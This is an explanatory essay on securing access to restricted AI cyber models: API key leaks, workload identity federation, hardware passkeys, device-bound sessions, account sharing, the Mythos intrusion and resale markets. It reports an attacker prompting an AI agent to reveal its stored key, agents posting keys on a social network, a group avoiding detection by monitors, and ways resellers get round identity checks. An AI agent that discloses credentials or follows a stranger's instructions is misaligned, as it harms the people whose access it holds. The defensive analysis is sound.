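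Ownership checks also put honest applicants at a disadvantage. Under Anthropic's rule, a company that reports a 60% Chinese owner loses access, while one that hides the same owner behind a nominee may get it. A provider can reduce the advantage of hiding an owner by asking higher-tier applicants to declare their beneficial owners and report any change. If a declaration turns out to be false, the provider can withdraw access for that reason alone, without having to prove that anyone misused the model.

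## Can an API key carry trust?

A company that has declared its owners truthfully and passed every other check still has to give its programs a way to call the model. Usually this is an API key, which someone at the company creates on the provider's website and stores where the programs can read it.

An ordinary key is a bearer credential, so it proves only that the sender has a copy. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested keys that companies had accidentally published on their websites by sending harmless requests with them. The services accepted 1,748 of the credentials, although the researchers had no connection with the owners.

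The owner of a key may not know what it allows, either. Demir and colleagues warned a developer whose software runs in radio transmitters for drones and toys that his GitHub credential was public. He replied that it could only read public code, but then checked and found that it gave full access. Anyone who had copied it could have changed the software.

### How keys leak

Developers have to store API keys where their programs can read them, and other people can often read them there too. For example, the software that builds a website may include a key meant for the company's own server in the JavaScript that every visitor's browser downloads.

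Demir and colleagues searched a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million websites for strings that looked like credentials, then tested those for 14 services. Of the 1,748 that worked, 181 were OpenAI keys. Another 856 strings looked like OpenAI keys but no longer worked, mostly because their owners had revoked or replaced them. The number of exposed keys must be higher, since the researchers checked only landing pages and only those 14 services.

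Far more keys leak through published code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

GitGuardian's software finds secrets by recognizing the patterns that particular services use in their keys, and uses machine learning to find those without a fixed format. It doesn't check whether a secret works unless the secret is of a type it is likely to misidentify, so the total may include some dead keys. The company added many detectors for AI services in 2025, which may account for part of the 81% rise. The 2026 paper *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* calls GitGuardian's count for the previous year "a vendor measurement, not a census". Even if the count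 is several times too high, hundreds of thousands of AI keys leaked in a year.

A key also tends to end up in several places. GitGuardian analyzed the data that a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 infected machines, more than half of them automated build servers. GitGuardian found at least 3,760 secrets that still worked, each stored in about eight places on the same machine. A developer who deletes a key from one file may therefore leave seven other copies.

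### What thieves do with stolen AI access

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had an API key stolen in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held the key. A bug in the researcher's AI-written dashboard turned off the login requirement and left the server open to the internet for several days. According to METR (2026), the attacker got the key by prompting an agent to reveal it, then spent three weeks using model access worth about $600,000.

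METR was slow to notice the theft because its own tests use models heavily. The model developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill and the key had no spending limit. The stolen key worked only with public models. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models and models without safeguards under stricter controls, and it believes the attacker didn't reach them. If one of those keys had been on the server, the attacker could have used a model that the developer had shared only because it trusted METR.

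Other thieves resell the access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group, Storm-2139, collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services. The group altered what the services would do and sold access, with instructions for producing material such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The buyers didn't have to pass any check, because they were using legitimate customers' accounts.

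This kind of theft is common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google, 2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI credentials, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day. Attackers also use the stolen access for hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found criminals selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys.

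One leaked key can lead to many others. In May 2026, LiteLLM, an open-source tool popular with AI developers, accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system. Its developers noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key in October to take over LiteLLM's code and distribute a version that stole users' credentials. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access.

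### Temporary credentials and roles

Cloud companies faced this problem earlier, because a leaked cloud key can expose a customer's servers and data. AWS advises customers to avoid long-lived keys where they can. Instead, employees use single sign-on through their employer's identity provider, and a program assumes a role, which is a named set of permissions with no password or permanent key of its own. Both receive temporary credentials, and those for a role can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours.

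Under this arrangement, the permission belongs to the role, and the credential only identifies the role. An administrator who wants to stop a program from reading a database can change the role without having to find every copy of a key. Google Cloud works similarly. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains that a program on Google's servers can request a signed token that identifies the service account it runs under, which is an identity for a program rather than a human user.

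Temporary credentials are safer than permanent keys because they expire, but they are often bearer credentials too, so they are still worth stealing. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyzed data that malware had stolen from 5,871 machines and found thousands of session tokens that hadn't expired. A thief with such a token can skip the login, including any multi-factor check. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but the attack is well known.

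### Workload identity federation, step by step

Anthropic introduced a version of the cloud approach for its API in June 2026. In workload identity federation, a program authenticates through an identity provider the customer already uses and receives a short-lived token from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how this differs from using an ordinary key: "A workspace API key is a credential, whereas a service account has credentials."

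Suppose a security company runs an automated scanner on Google Cloud and wants it to call Claude. An administrator first registers Google as an issuer, meaning a provider whose signatures Anthropic should accept for this customer. The administrator then creates an Anthropic service account for the scanner and adds it to the approved workspace. Finally, a federation rule connects the two by stating which Google tokens may act as that service account. From then on, the process is automatic:

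1. The scanner asks Google for an identity token. This is a small signed document that names the issuer (Google), the subject (the scanner's Google service account), the audience (Anthropic) and an expiry time.
2. The scanner sends the token to Anthropic and names the federation rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic uses Google's public keys to check the signature, then compares the token with the rule. Every condition in the rule has to match.
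4. Anthropic sends back an access token for the service account.
5. The scanner includes the access token in each request to Claude. Its software gets a new one about two minutes before the old one expires.

The access token normally has the same permissions as an ordinary workspace key, but for less time. Customers can choose a lifetime between one minute and 24 hours, and Anthropic's setup tool suggests ten minutes. Anthropic limits this lifetime to twice the time left on the identity token, with a minimum of one minute. If the customer chooses an hour but the identity token expires in ten minutes, the access token lasts 20 minutes.

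Giving each program its own service account instead of a shared key also improves accountability, because Anthropic can record each exchange and request under the right account, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

### What an attacker still has to steal

Federation removes the permanent key, but an attacker has other targets.

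| What the attacker gets | What they can do | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary API key | Call the model from another computer | Someone revokes the key, or it expires |
| The scanner's access token | Call the model from another computer | The token expires, often within an hour |
| The scanner's identity token | Exchange it for an access token, if the scanner hasn't already done so | The scanner uses it first, or it expires |
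| Control of the scanner's server | Keep requesting new tokens | The customer regains control or disables the rule |
| Control of the identity provider | Create tokens for any program that the rules accept | The customer removes the attacker and stops trusting the provider's old signing keys |

By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token only once if it carries a unique ID, so a stolen copy may already be useless. Control of the server is much more valuable to an attacker. METR's attacker had also installed a login credential on the researcher's server to get back in. Federation wouldn't have stopped this attacker if METR's rule had accepted tokens from that server. But a rule that accepted only programs in METR's own cloud account would have refused a researcher's personal server.

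Some customers also keep a permanent secret elsewhere. In *Integrate with Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, a guide for the open-source identity provider authentik, the program uses a stored client secret to request its identity token. Anyone who copied that secret could request identity tokens too, so the customer has to protect it as carefully as an API key. A program on Google Cloud doesn't need a stored secret because Google already knows which service account it runs under.

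If a program can find both an API key and its federation settings, Anthropic's software uses the key. A company switching to federation could therefore set it up correctly and still send the old key for months, until someone removes it from the program's settings. Copies may exist elsewhere, so Anthropic tells customers to delete the key in the Console too.

A badly written rule can give access to programs nobody meant to include. A rule can require an exact subject or, with an asterisk at the end, accept every subject that begins the same way. Suppose a company names its programs "prod:scanner" and "prod:billing", and an administrator writes a rule for the scanner's service account that accepts "prod:*". The billing program, and anyone who breaks into it, can then get a token for that account.

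Google signs identity tokens for all its cloud customers under one issuer name, so a careless enough rule could accept another customer's program. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Okta* advises customers to match the program's exact ID, check the token's audience and write a separate rule for each application. The customer's administrator writes these rules, so a company that has passed Anthropic's vetting can still give its elevated access to the wrong program by misplacing an asterisk in a rule.

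### The end of keys in Anthropic's cyber program

Anthropic is removing ordinary API keys from its Cyber Verification Program. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access customers can still use keys that expire within seven days. From then on, this tier won't accept any API keys. Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require customers to turn keys off.

The instructions for the two higher tiers are confusing because Anthropic also asks applicants to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days. The attestation may refer to keys the organization uses for other work, but Anthropic doesn't explain. A red team that set up weekly key replacement to prepare for approval would still have to move to federation before it could use its access through the Console.

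Setting keys to expire automatically is also safer than relying on developers to replace them. A developer who creates a new key every Monday may forget to delete the old one, but a key with a seven-day limit stops working anyway.

The new requirement will be hardest on people who work alone. An independent researcher can paste a key into a script on a home computer in a minute, but running the script unattended without a key requires an identity provider, which could be a service they already use, such as GitHub's automation system. For work at the keyboard, Anthropic offers a login command that doesn't need a stored key. Someone who can find software vulnerabilities can manage this setup, and the extra work seems justified for a tier that includes a Mythos model.

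### OpenAI's project keys and address lists

OpenAI still lets Daybreak customers use API keys, but each key is tied to one project and works with Daybreak only if that project has it turned on. Someone who steals the key to an approved bank's customer-service chatbot can run up the bank's bill but can't use Daybreak, unless the bank turned it on for the chatbot's project too. A key stolen from the security team's project is much more dangerous because it gives the thief Daybreak access.

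By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, which would stop a person who finds the key in published code and tries it from home. It wouldn't stop an attacker who controls a computer on the customer's network, because the requests would come from an approved address. METR's attacker had access to the server where the key was stored, and could have sent requests through that server.

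The protection also depends on which addresses the customer lists. Few people can send a request from the scanner's own address, but if the list includes an address that a whole office shares, everyone in the office can send one, including visitors on the same network. Cloud programs may change addresses when they restart, so customers have a reason to list more addresses than they need.

OpenAI's list restricts which networks a stolen credential works from, and Anthropic's federation makes credentials expire. A provider could require both, so that a thief would have to use the token from an approved network before it expired.

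### Tokens that a thief can't use alone

A provider can go further and issue a sender-constrained token, which is tied to a pair of cryptographic keys. The program creates the pair, shares the public key and never sends the private one. The provider puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. On each connection or request, the program has to prove that it holds the private key, so a copy of the token is useless without that key.

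Mutual TLS adds the proof to the encrypted connection. Normally, only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens, but with mutual TLS the program also presents one and proves that it has the certificate's private key. The server then checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint in the token. This can be awkward for companies whose traffic passes through an intermediate server, because the program's encrypted connection may end there instead of at the provider.

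DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) adds the proof to the request. The program signs a short statement containing the request's web address and method, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. An attacker who copies the token and the statement can't use them at a different address. If the server stores recent numbers, the attacker can't repeat the original request either.

Both methods fail if the attacker steals the private key as well. If a program stores its token and its private key in the same folder, the same malware may steal both. A hardware chip that never releases the private key prevents theft of the key, although malware on the machine might still get signatures from the chip.

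These methods also need support from every system involved. According to Anthropic's guide for Okta customers, they might have to turn off Okta's DPoP requirement for the sample setup to work. The Okta token is then a bearer credential, and the customer relies on its short lifetime and on Anthropic's refusal to accept it twice.

### When an AI agent makes the call

An AI agent often needs credentials to do its work, and unlike most programs, it may reveal them if someone asks, as METR's agent did. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had posted 572 strings that looked like API keys. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key, though some may have been fake or expired.

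Better instructions to the agent may help, but keeping the credential away from the model is safer. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* proposes storing credentials in a vault. When the agent requests an action, separate software retrieves the credential and makes the call. The agent would never have the key, so it couldn't reveal it, but a stranger could still persuade it to request a harmful action.

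Each agent should also have its own identity. WSO2, an identity software company, tells its customers to put both the issuer and the agent's ID in the federation rule so that one agent can't impersonate another. Anthropic uses a similar method in the opposite direction. When Claude connects to a customer's systems, it presents a token signed by Anthropic, and the customer's system checks that the token belongs to the right organization before deciding what Claude may do.

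Giving the agent its own identity doesn't show who told it to act. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to investigate a security alert. The agent calls a restricted model 200 times, and one request is for help breaking into a server her company doesn't own. If the agent used her login, the log lists 200 requests from her, and she may be blamed for a decision the agent made. If the agent used its own service account, the log identifies the agent but not the analyst. The provider needs both names to find out what happened and to decide whether to cut off the analyst, the agent or the whole company.

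*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many existing login systems, to record both a person and the agent acting for them. One token identifies the person and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, records that the person authorized the agent, and can limit what the agent may do and for how long. A service receiving a request can check the tokens and keep them with its logs.

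With this design, the analyst couldn't plausibly deny having started the agent, and her employer could cancel the delegation without closing her account. But the delegation token would show only that she had authorized an investigation, and she might never have approved the break-in. She could limit the agent to a list of her company's servers, and her company's software could enforce that limit whenever the agent tried to connect to a server. The model provider would have more trouble enforcing it, because a request for an exploit may not include the target server.

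## What does binding access to a device add?

Unlike a program in a data center, a person at a keyboard can touch a physical object. For sensitive accounts, a provider can require a security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. The key holds a passkey, so someone who has learned only the user's password can't log in.

### Logging in with a passkey

Suppose an analyst registers a security key with her ChatGPT account. The device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that website, keeps the private key and sends OpenAI the public one. OpenAI can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key, but not to produce them, so a thief who copied the public key from OpenAI's servers couldn't use it to log in.

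When the analyst logs in later, five things happen:

1. OpenAI's server sends her browser a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the page she is on and passes both to the security key.
3. She touches the security key and, if it asks, types a PIN.
4. The security key signs the challenge and the address with its private key.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are the right ones.

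A fake login page can't use the analyst's passkey because the passkey is tied to the real site's address. If she had used a password and a six-digit code, the page could have passed both to the real site within seconds. The page can also pass along OpenAI's challenge, but her browser reports the fake page's address and her security key has no passkey for it, so the attacker gets no signature that OpenAI would accept. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, says this defeats attacks in which a fraudulent page sits between the user and the real service.

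Phones and password managers can copy many passkeys to a user's other devices through an online account, which is convenient when a phone breaks. But anyone who takes over that account may get the passkeys too, and some password managers let users share passkeys with other people. A passkey bound to a hardware security key stays on that key, so only one person can hold it at a time.

### OpenAI's hardware rule

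OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security on April 30, 2026, as an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack. It replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys and turns off account recovery by email and text message (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). If email recovery stayed on, an attacker could bypass the passkey by breaking into the user's email and requesting a reset.

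On June 1, OpenAI made the setting compulsory for individuals using its most permissive cyber models, but a passkey on a phone was still enough. In July, it announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from September 1. Biometric Update reported that members who didn't comply could keep using ChatGPT, but with standard model access. In August, OpenAI repeated the September date and applied the rule to all individual Daybreak accounts.

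Yubico (2026), which makes the security keys that OpenAI offers at a discount, announced on September 1 that the requirement had taken effect, but OpenAI extended the deadline for existing members to October 1. A member who loses approval by breaking the security rules must now fix their setup, verify their identity again and wait for another review, which they may not pass.

The rule may be weaker than it sounds, because Advanced Account Security requires two login methods but only one has to be a hardware key. The other can be a passkey that syncs between devices, and OpenAI tells members they can keep such passkeys for signing in. OpenAI doesn't say in its instructions that a Daybreak session must begin with the hardware key. If a synced passkey is enough, an attacker who takes over a member's password manager could sign in without the hardware. A member can avoid this by registering two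 hardware keys and deleting all other login methods.

### The security key, the computer and the person

A provider may want to know that the analyst's security key was present, that her computer is safe and that she is the person using it. A passkey login is good evidence only that the key was present.

During registration, the security key can also send an attestation, a statement that identifies the security key's model and is signed with a signing key from the manufacturer. OpenAI requires this from individual Daybreak members, which lets it reject passkeys stored in software and security key models it doesn't accept. But the attestation describes only the security key, and the analyst could plug that key into a well-protected work laptop or an infected computer at a hotel.

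Evidence about the computer has to come from the computer itself or from whoever manages it. On a managed laptop, the employer's software enforces settings such as disk encryption and automatic updates, and reports whether they are on. The employer's login system can then block a laptop that doesn't meet the rules.

A security chip in the laptop can make such a report harder to fake by signing a record of the software that ran as the machine started. This is also called device attestation, but it differs from the security key's statement, which identifies the key's model. The signed record can show that the laptop started normally on Monday morning, but it doesn't cover an infected attachment the analyst opens that afternoon.

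An AI company usually can't run these checks on a customer's laptops. Anthropic appears to rely on employers to attest to the managed devices in its top tier, but freelancers have no employer to do this. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI considers "device health" when it verifies individuals, but doesn't explain what OpenAI measures.

Showing that the right person is using the computer is the hardest of the three. A PIN shows only that the user knows it. A fingerprint reader on a security key compares the finger with one enrolled earlier, but nobody has compared that enrolled finger with a passport. A security key in each laptop would have made the North Korean workers' scheme less convenient, but the Americans who kept the laptops at home could have touched the key when a login required it.

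Individuals can also hand over a security key on purpose. A member with two registered keys can keep one and mail the other to a friend. The member could also log in on the friend's laptop, take the key home and leave the session open.

Yubico argues in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that the mandate makes accounts harder to exploit at scale, because criminals profit from "creating, validating, and reselling compromised accounts". Yubico sells the hardware, but its argument is sound for stolen accounts. A thief can sell 1,000 stolen passwords in an afternoon, but none would open an account that accepts only passkeys. The argument is weaker when owners sell their own accounts, though having to mail a device to each buyer would at least slow the trade.

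### After the login

After login, the browser sends a session secret called a cookie with each request instead of using the passkey again. An ordinary cookie is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies it doesn't have to get past the passkey, as Helme (2026) explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials*.

Thieves usually get cookies through malware, then use the cookies or sell them. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that malware can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies, and that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system.

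Advanced Account Security deals with stolen session cookies mainly by making sessions shorter. Members also get an email about each login and can end sessions they don't recognize, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. The emails probably won't reveal a stolen cookie, though, because the thief doesn't log in.

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC), which Google developed with Microsoft, address the theft more directly. When the analyst logs in, her browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the computer's security chip and sends the public key to the site. The site issues a cookie that expires soon. To get the next cookie, the browser has to sign a message with the private key, which can't leave the chip. A thief can still copy the current cookie to another computer, but can't renew it there.

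Suppose an ordinary cookie lasts 30 days and a device-bound one lasts ten minutes. If malware steals each at a random moment, the thief can use the ordinary cookie for 15 days on average and the device-bound one for five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to get one exploit from a restricted model, but not to resell the account.

The malware can also stay on the analyst's computer and send its requests from there. Google accepts this limit. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), the notice announcing the feature's release in Chrome, argues that malware is easier to detect when it has to act on the victim's own machine. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft for protected Google sessions, but give no figure.

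Another weakness is that the browser creates the DBSC keys at login without linking them to the analyst's security key. Google is working on a way to bind a session to a hardware key that the site already trusts. It also wants to extend the protection across single sign-on, so that a session at one company's site stays tied to the device that logged in at another's. That would help AI providers whose customers log in through an employer.

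In 2026, support for DBSC was still patchy:

- Chrome introduced it on Windows in version 145 and began adding it on Macs in version 147. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found that Google had put his own Mac in a comparison group with the necessary software turned off.
- In May, Google turned it on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).
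- Report URI, a web security company, has offered it at every login since September 1. The company believes it was one of the first outside Google to do so, as Helme (2026) writes in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*.
- Vercel, which hosts websites, was introducing it in November, according to Zorz (2026), in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*.

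When Chrome announced the release of DBSC in February, the developers of the browser engines behind Firefox and Safari had taken no public position on it. A browser without DBSC ignores the site's offer and keeps using an ordinary cookie, so a site can add DBSC without locking anyone out, but some users will have no protection and may not know it. A provider could require DBSC for its most dangerous models, which seems reasonable to ask of professional security teams.

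### Lost keys and accounts that can't enroll

Protecting an account from thieves also makes its owner more likely to get locked out. A member who has lost every login method can regain access with a recovery key, a single-use code saved during setup, but only after a 48-hour wait. The wait presumably gives the real owner time to notice if a thief has found the code. But a security analyst who loses her hardware on Friday night, during an attack on her employer, can't get back into her account until Sunday night.

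A member who loses the recovery keys as well may lose the account for good, and OpenAI says its support staff can't restore it. Opening a new account may not help, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it makes an exception for people who are locked out.

Backups prevent most of these losses if people store them separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 5,000 members with two hardware keys each, and that each key has a 3% chance of going missing in a year. If the losses are independent, four or five members would lose both keys that year. If everyone kept both on the same key ring, about 150 would. Yubico designed one of the two models in its OpenAI bundle to stay in a laptop's port, so a member who carries the other in the laptop bag could lose both in one theft.

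Some members couldn't enroll in Advanced Account Security because it isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts or for email addresses on a domain that a company has claimed with OpenAI. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a member who had been in the program since April wrote that a work address wasn't eligible. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, and the member created one, but it failed verification. The one-account limit may have been the cause, though the member never got an explanation. The employer could apply as an organization instead, but that requires a willing administrator.

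*OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, by the research firm Forrester, describes other drawbacks. Somebody has to buy, ship and replace the hardware. People with limited dexterity or vision may find it hard to use, and it may be unavailable in some countries. Forrester suggests that passkeys stored in software and synced by a password manager, combined with continuous checks on the user, could be more convenient. This would reduce lockouts but also make the password manager a more attractive target. For a model that writes working exploits, I think the hardware is worth these drawbacks, provided that OpenAI finds a better way to help people who lose it.

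### Why a device shouldn't hold the grant

Device-based rules suit programs poorly, and short-lived tokens suit them better. A company's scanner may move between cloud machines during the day, with no one nearby to touch a security key. Forrester points out that requiring a passkey for API calls would prevent full automation, while exempting some calls would leave an opening for session theft.

For people, a provider could in theory approve the security key itself and serve whoever holds it. This would protect privacy, since the provider wouldn't need a name. But anyone who stole the key and its PIN would have the same claim to access as the original owner, and the provider would have no record of whose access to restore. It also couldn't hold anyone responsible for misuse, and someone it had banned could buy a new device.

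OpenAI instead uses the hardware to protect an account whose owner it has verified, so a member who loses one security key can log in with another and keep Daybreak access. OpenAI says that starting account recovery doesn't by itself remove the approval, as long as the account still meets the security rules.

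## What happens when approved users share or resell access?

A verified user can mail a spare security key to a friend, and an approved company can let its customers query the model. In both cases, the provider receives valid credentials from an approved account, but someone the provider never checked decides what to ask.

### Four explanations for the same log

Suppose a security firm has elevated access, and requests from one analyst's account double in a week. Many of the new requests come at night from a city where the firm has no office. A thief may have copied the analyst's session. The analyst may have lent her login to a traveling colleague or sold access to strangers. Or the firm may have connected her account to a product, so its customers now write the requests.

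| What happened | What still holds | What has failed |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the credential | The checks on the firm and on the analyst | Authentication, because the caller isn't the analyst |
| The analyst lent it to a colleague | The check on the firm, which employs them both | The link between the account and one person |
| The analyst sold it to strangers | The record of who she is and where she works | Her own promise, and the firm's control over who uses the model |
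| The firm is serving its customers | The checks on the firm, the analyst, the key and the device | No check has failed, but nobody has vetted the customers |

The provider needs to know whether access was stolen or sold because the remedies differ. If a thief has the analyst's credential, she and her employer both want him out, and the provider can often remove him by ending every session and requiring a new login with the security key. If the analyst is selling access, she can log in again herself and hand over the new session. Her employer would probably help if it knew, but an individual member may have no employer for the provider to ask.

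Lending an account to a colleague can be fairly harmless. If the colleague is on the analyst's testing team and could have had his own account, the main damage is that the log names the wrong person. If he works in marketing, the analyst has overridden the administrator's decision not to give him the model.

When the firm serves its customers, its credentials stay with the people they were issued to. The analyst is following her employer's instructions, and only the terms of the approval determine whether the firm may give them.

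### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only the partners in Project Glasswing, about 50 organizations, would get access. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

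Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

According to Bloomberg, one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group found the model by combining that member's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg also reported that the forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, and that the group had reached other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, wrote on April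 23 that the group reportedly still had access.

None of these reports mentions a sale. The case is closest to lending, except that the borrowers were strangers to the contractor.

Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used Mythos for cybersecurity, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the group's tasks as harmless. SiliconANGLE adds that the members reportedly avoided offensive tasks to avoid detection. If so, a monitor that looked only for dangerous requests would have missed the group.

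Some commentators thought that more dangerous intruders must also have got in. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies didn't have the model if a group of enthusiasts did. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already breached it. Neither offered evidence of a second intrusion. The enthusiasts had the advantage of knowing someone at the contractor, but the North Korean IT workers showed that a hostile state can get its own people hired.

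Lindner also said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He may be right about the numbers, but the reported route went through a contractor that evaluated models, so counting the people at Glasswing partners would have missed that route.

### What more vetting would have changed

Checking the contractor's registration would have achieved little, since Anthropic presumably knew whom it had hired. Asking about the contractor's systems, such as which workers could reach which models, could have helped more. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. Anthropic might have closed the gap by holding every vendor that could reach Mythos to the same security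 requirements as Glasswing partners.

The worker would probably have passed an identity check, because the forum member appears to have been a real employee using a real login. A background check might also have missed the worker's activity on Discord. Granting access only to named people would have been more useful. If only listed evaluators could use Mythos and this worker wasn't on the list, the credentials would have worked for other models but not for Mythos. If the worker was on the list, investigators would at least have had a name to start from.

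A device rule would probably have changed the most. If the credentials had worked only on laptops the contractor managed, the other members of the group couldn't have used them from home. The worker could still have typed in the others' requests or let them control the laptop remotely, but that would have been slower and left traces on a machine the contractor could inspect.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

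Organized resellers work on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, for a total of more than 16 million.

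None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with these companies and identified them largely from its own records, so outsiders can't easily check the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI, also a competitor, made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Still, two companies with separate records reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek.

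The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks of ordinary work. The individual requests looked ordinary too. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

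According to Anthropic, the developers got access through commercial services that resell Claude and other models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster" because a new account replaces each one the company bans.

Banning accounts one at a time does little to a business like that. Suppose a reseller has 20,000 accounts and the provider bans 500 a day. If the reseller opens 500 a day, its network never shrinks and its customers barely notice. But if the provider finds that one payment card paid for 2,000 of the accounts, it can close all of them and refuse the card in future. The reseller then has to buy many more cards, phone numbers and network connections to stop the provider from linking its accounts, which raises the cost of each one.

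Anthropic found links of this kind among the DeepSeek accounts, which shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, synchronized patterns. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular researchers through data attached to the requests. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the coordination harder to see. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans.

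None of this evidence shows that resellers sold elevated access. But Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for security research programs, educational accounts and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Some of them had apparently been posing as security researchers.

### The market for resold accounts

Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes how the resale business works. A customer in China sends requests to a "transfer station", a server in another country. The server forwards them to Anthropic as if they were its own and returns the answers, so Anthropic sees the server's network address instead of the customer's.

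These services charge as little as 10% of the official price. Some split one $200 subscription among several people or resell what other subscribers don't use. Others register accounts in bulk to collect free credit, or buy them with stolen credit cards. Operators may also sell records of their customers' requests and Claude's answers, although Qian couldn't verify how common that is.

According to Qian, some agents get around Anthropic's ID and selfie check by traveling to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America and recruiting people to pass it. Her evidence comes partly from informal conversations, so it doesn't show how many accounts start this way. For comparison, she cites a black market in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for under $30. If recruiting someone to pass the check costs about that much, a ban costs the reseller very little.

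Qian thinks Anthropic overemphasized rival laboratories. Most of the customers she describes are developers, students, professors and hobbyists who want a good model at a price they can afford. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study of these services, also cites regional restrictions and prices that individual researchers can't afford as reasons people use them. If they are right, shutting out three laboratories would still leave the resellers with many customers.

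Some customers who pay for Claude get a different model. Qian cites an audit of 17 services by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. Models that the services sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official version scored about 84%. The size of the resale market therefore overstates how much access to the best models is leaking.

The trade has continued since. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the market had expanded rapidly.

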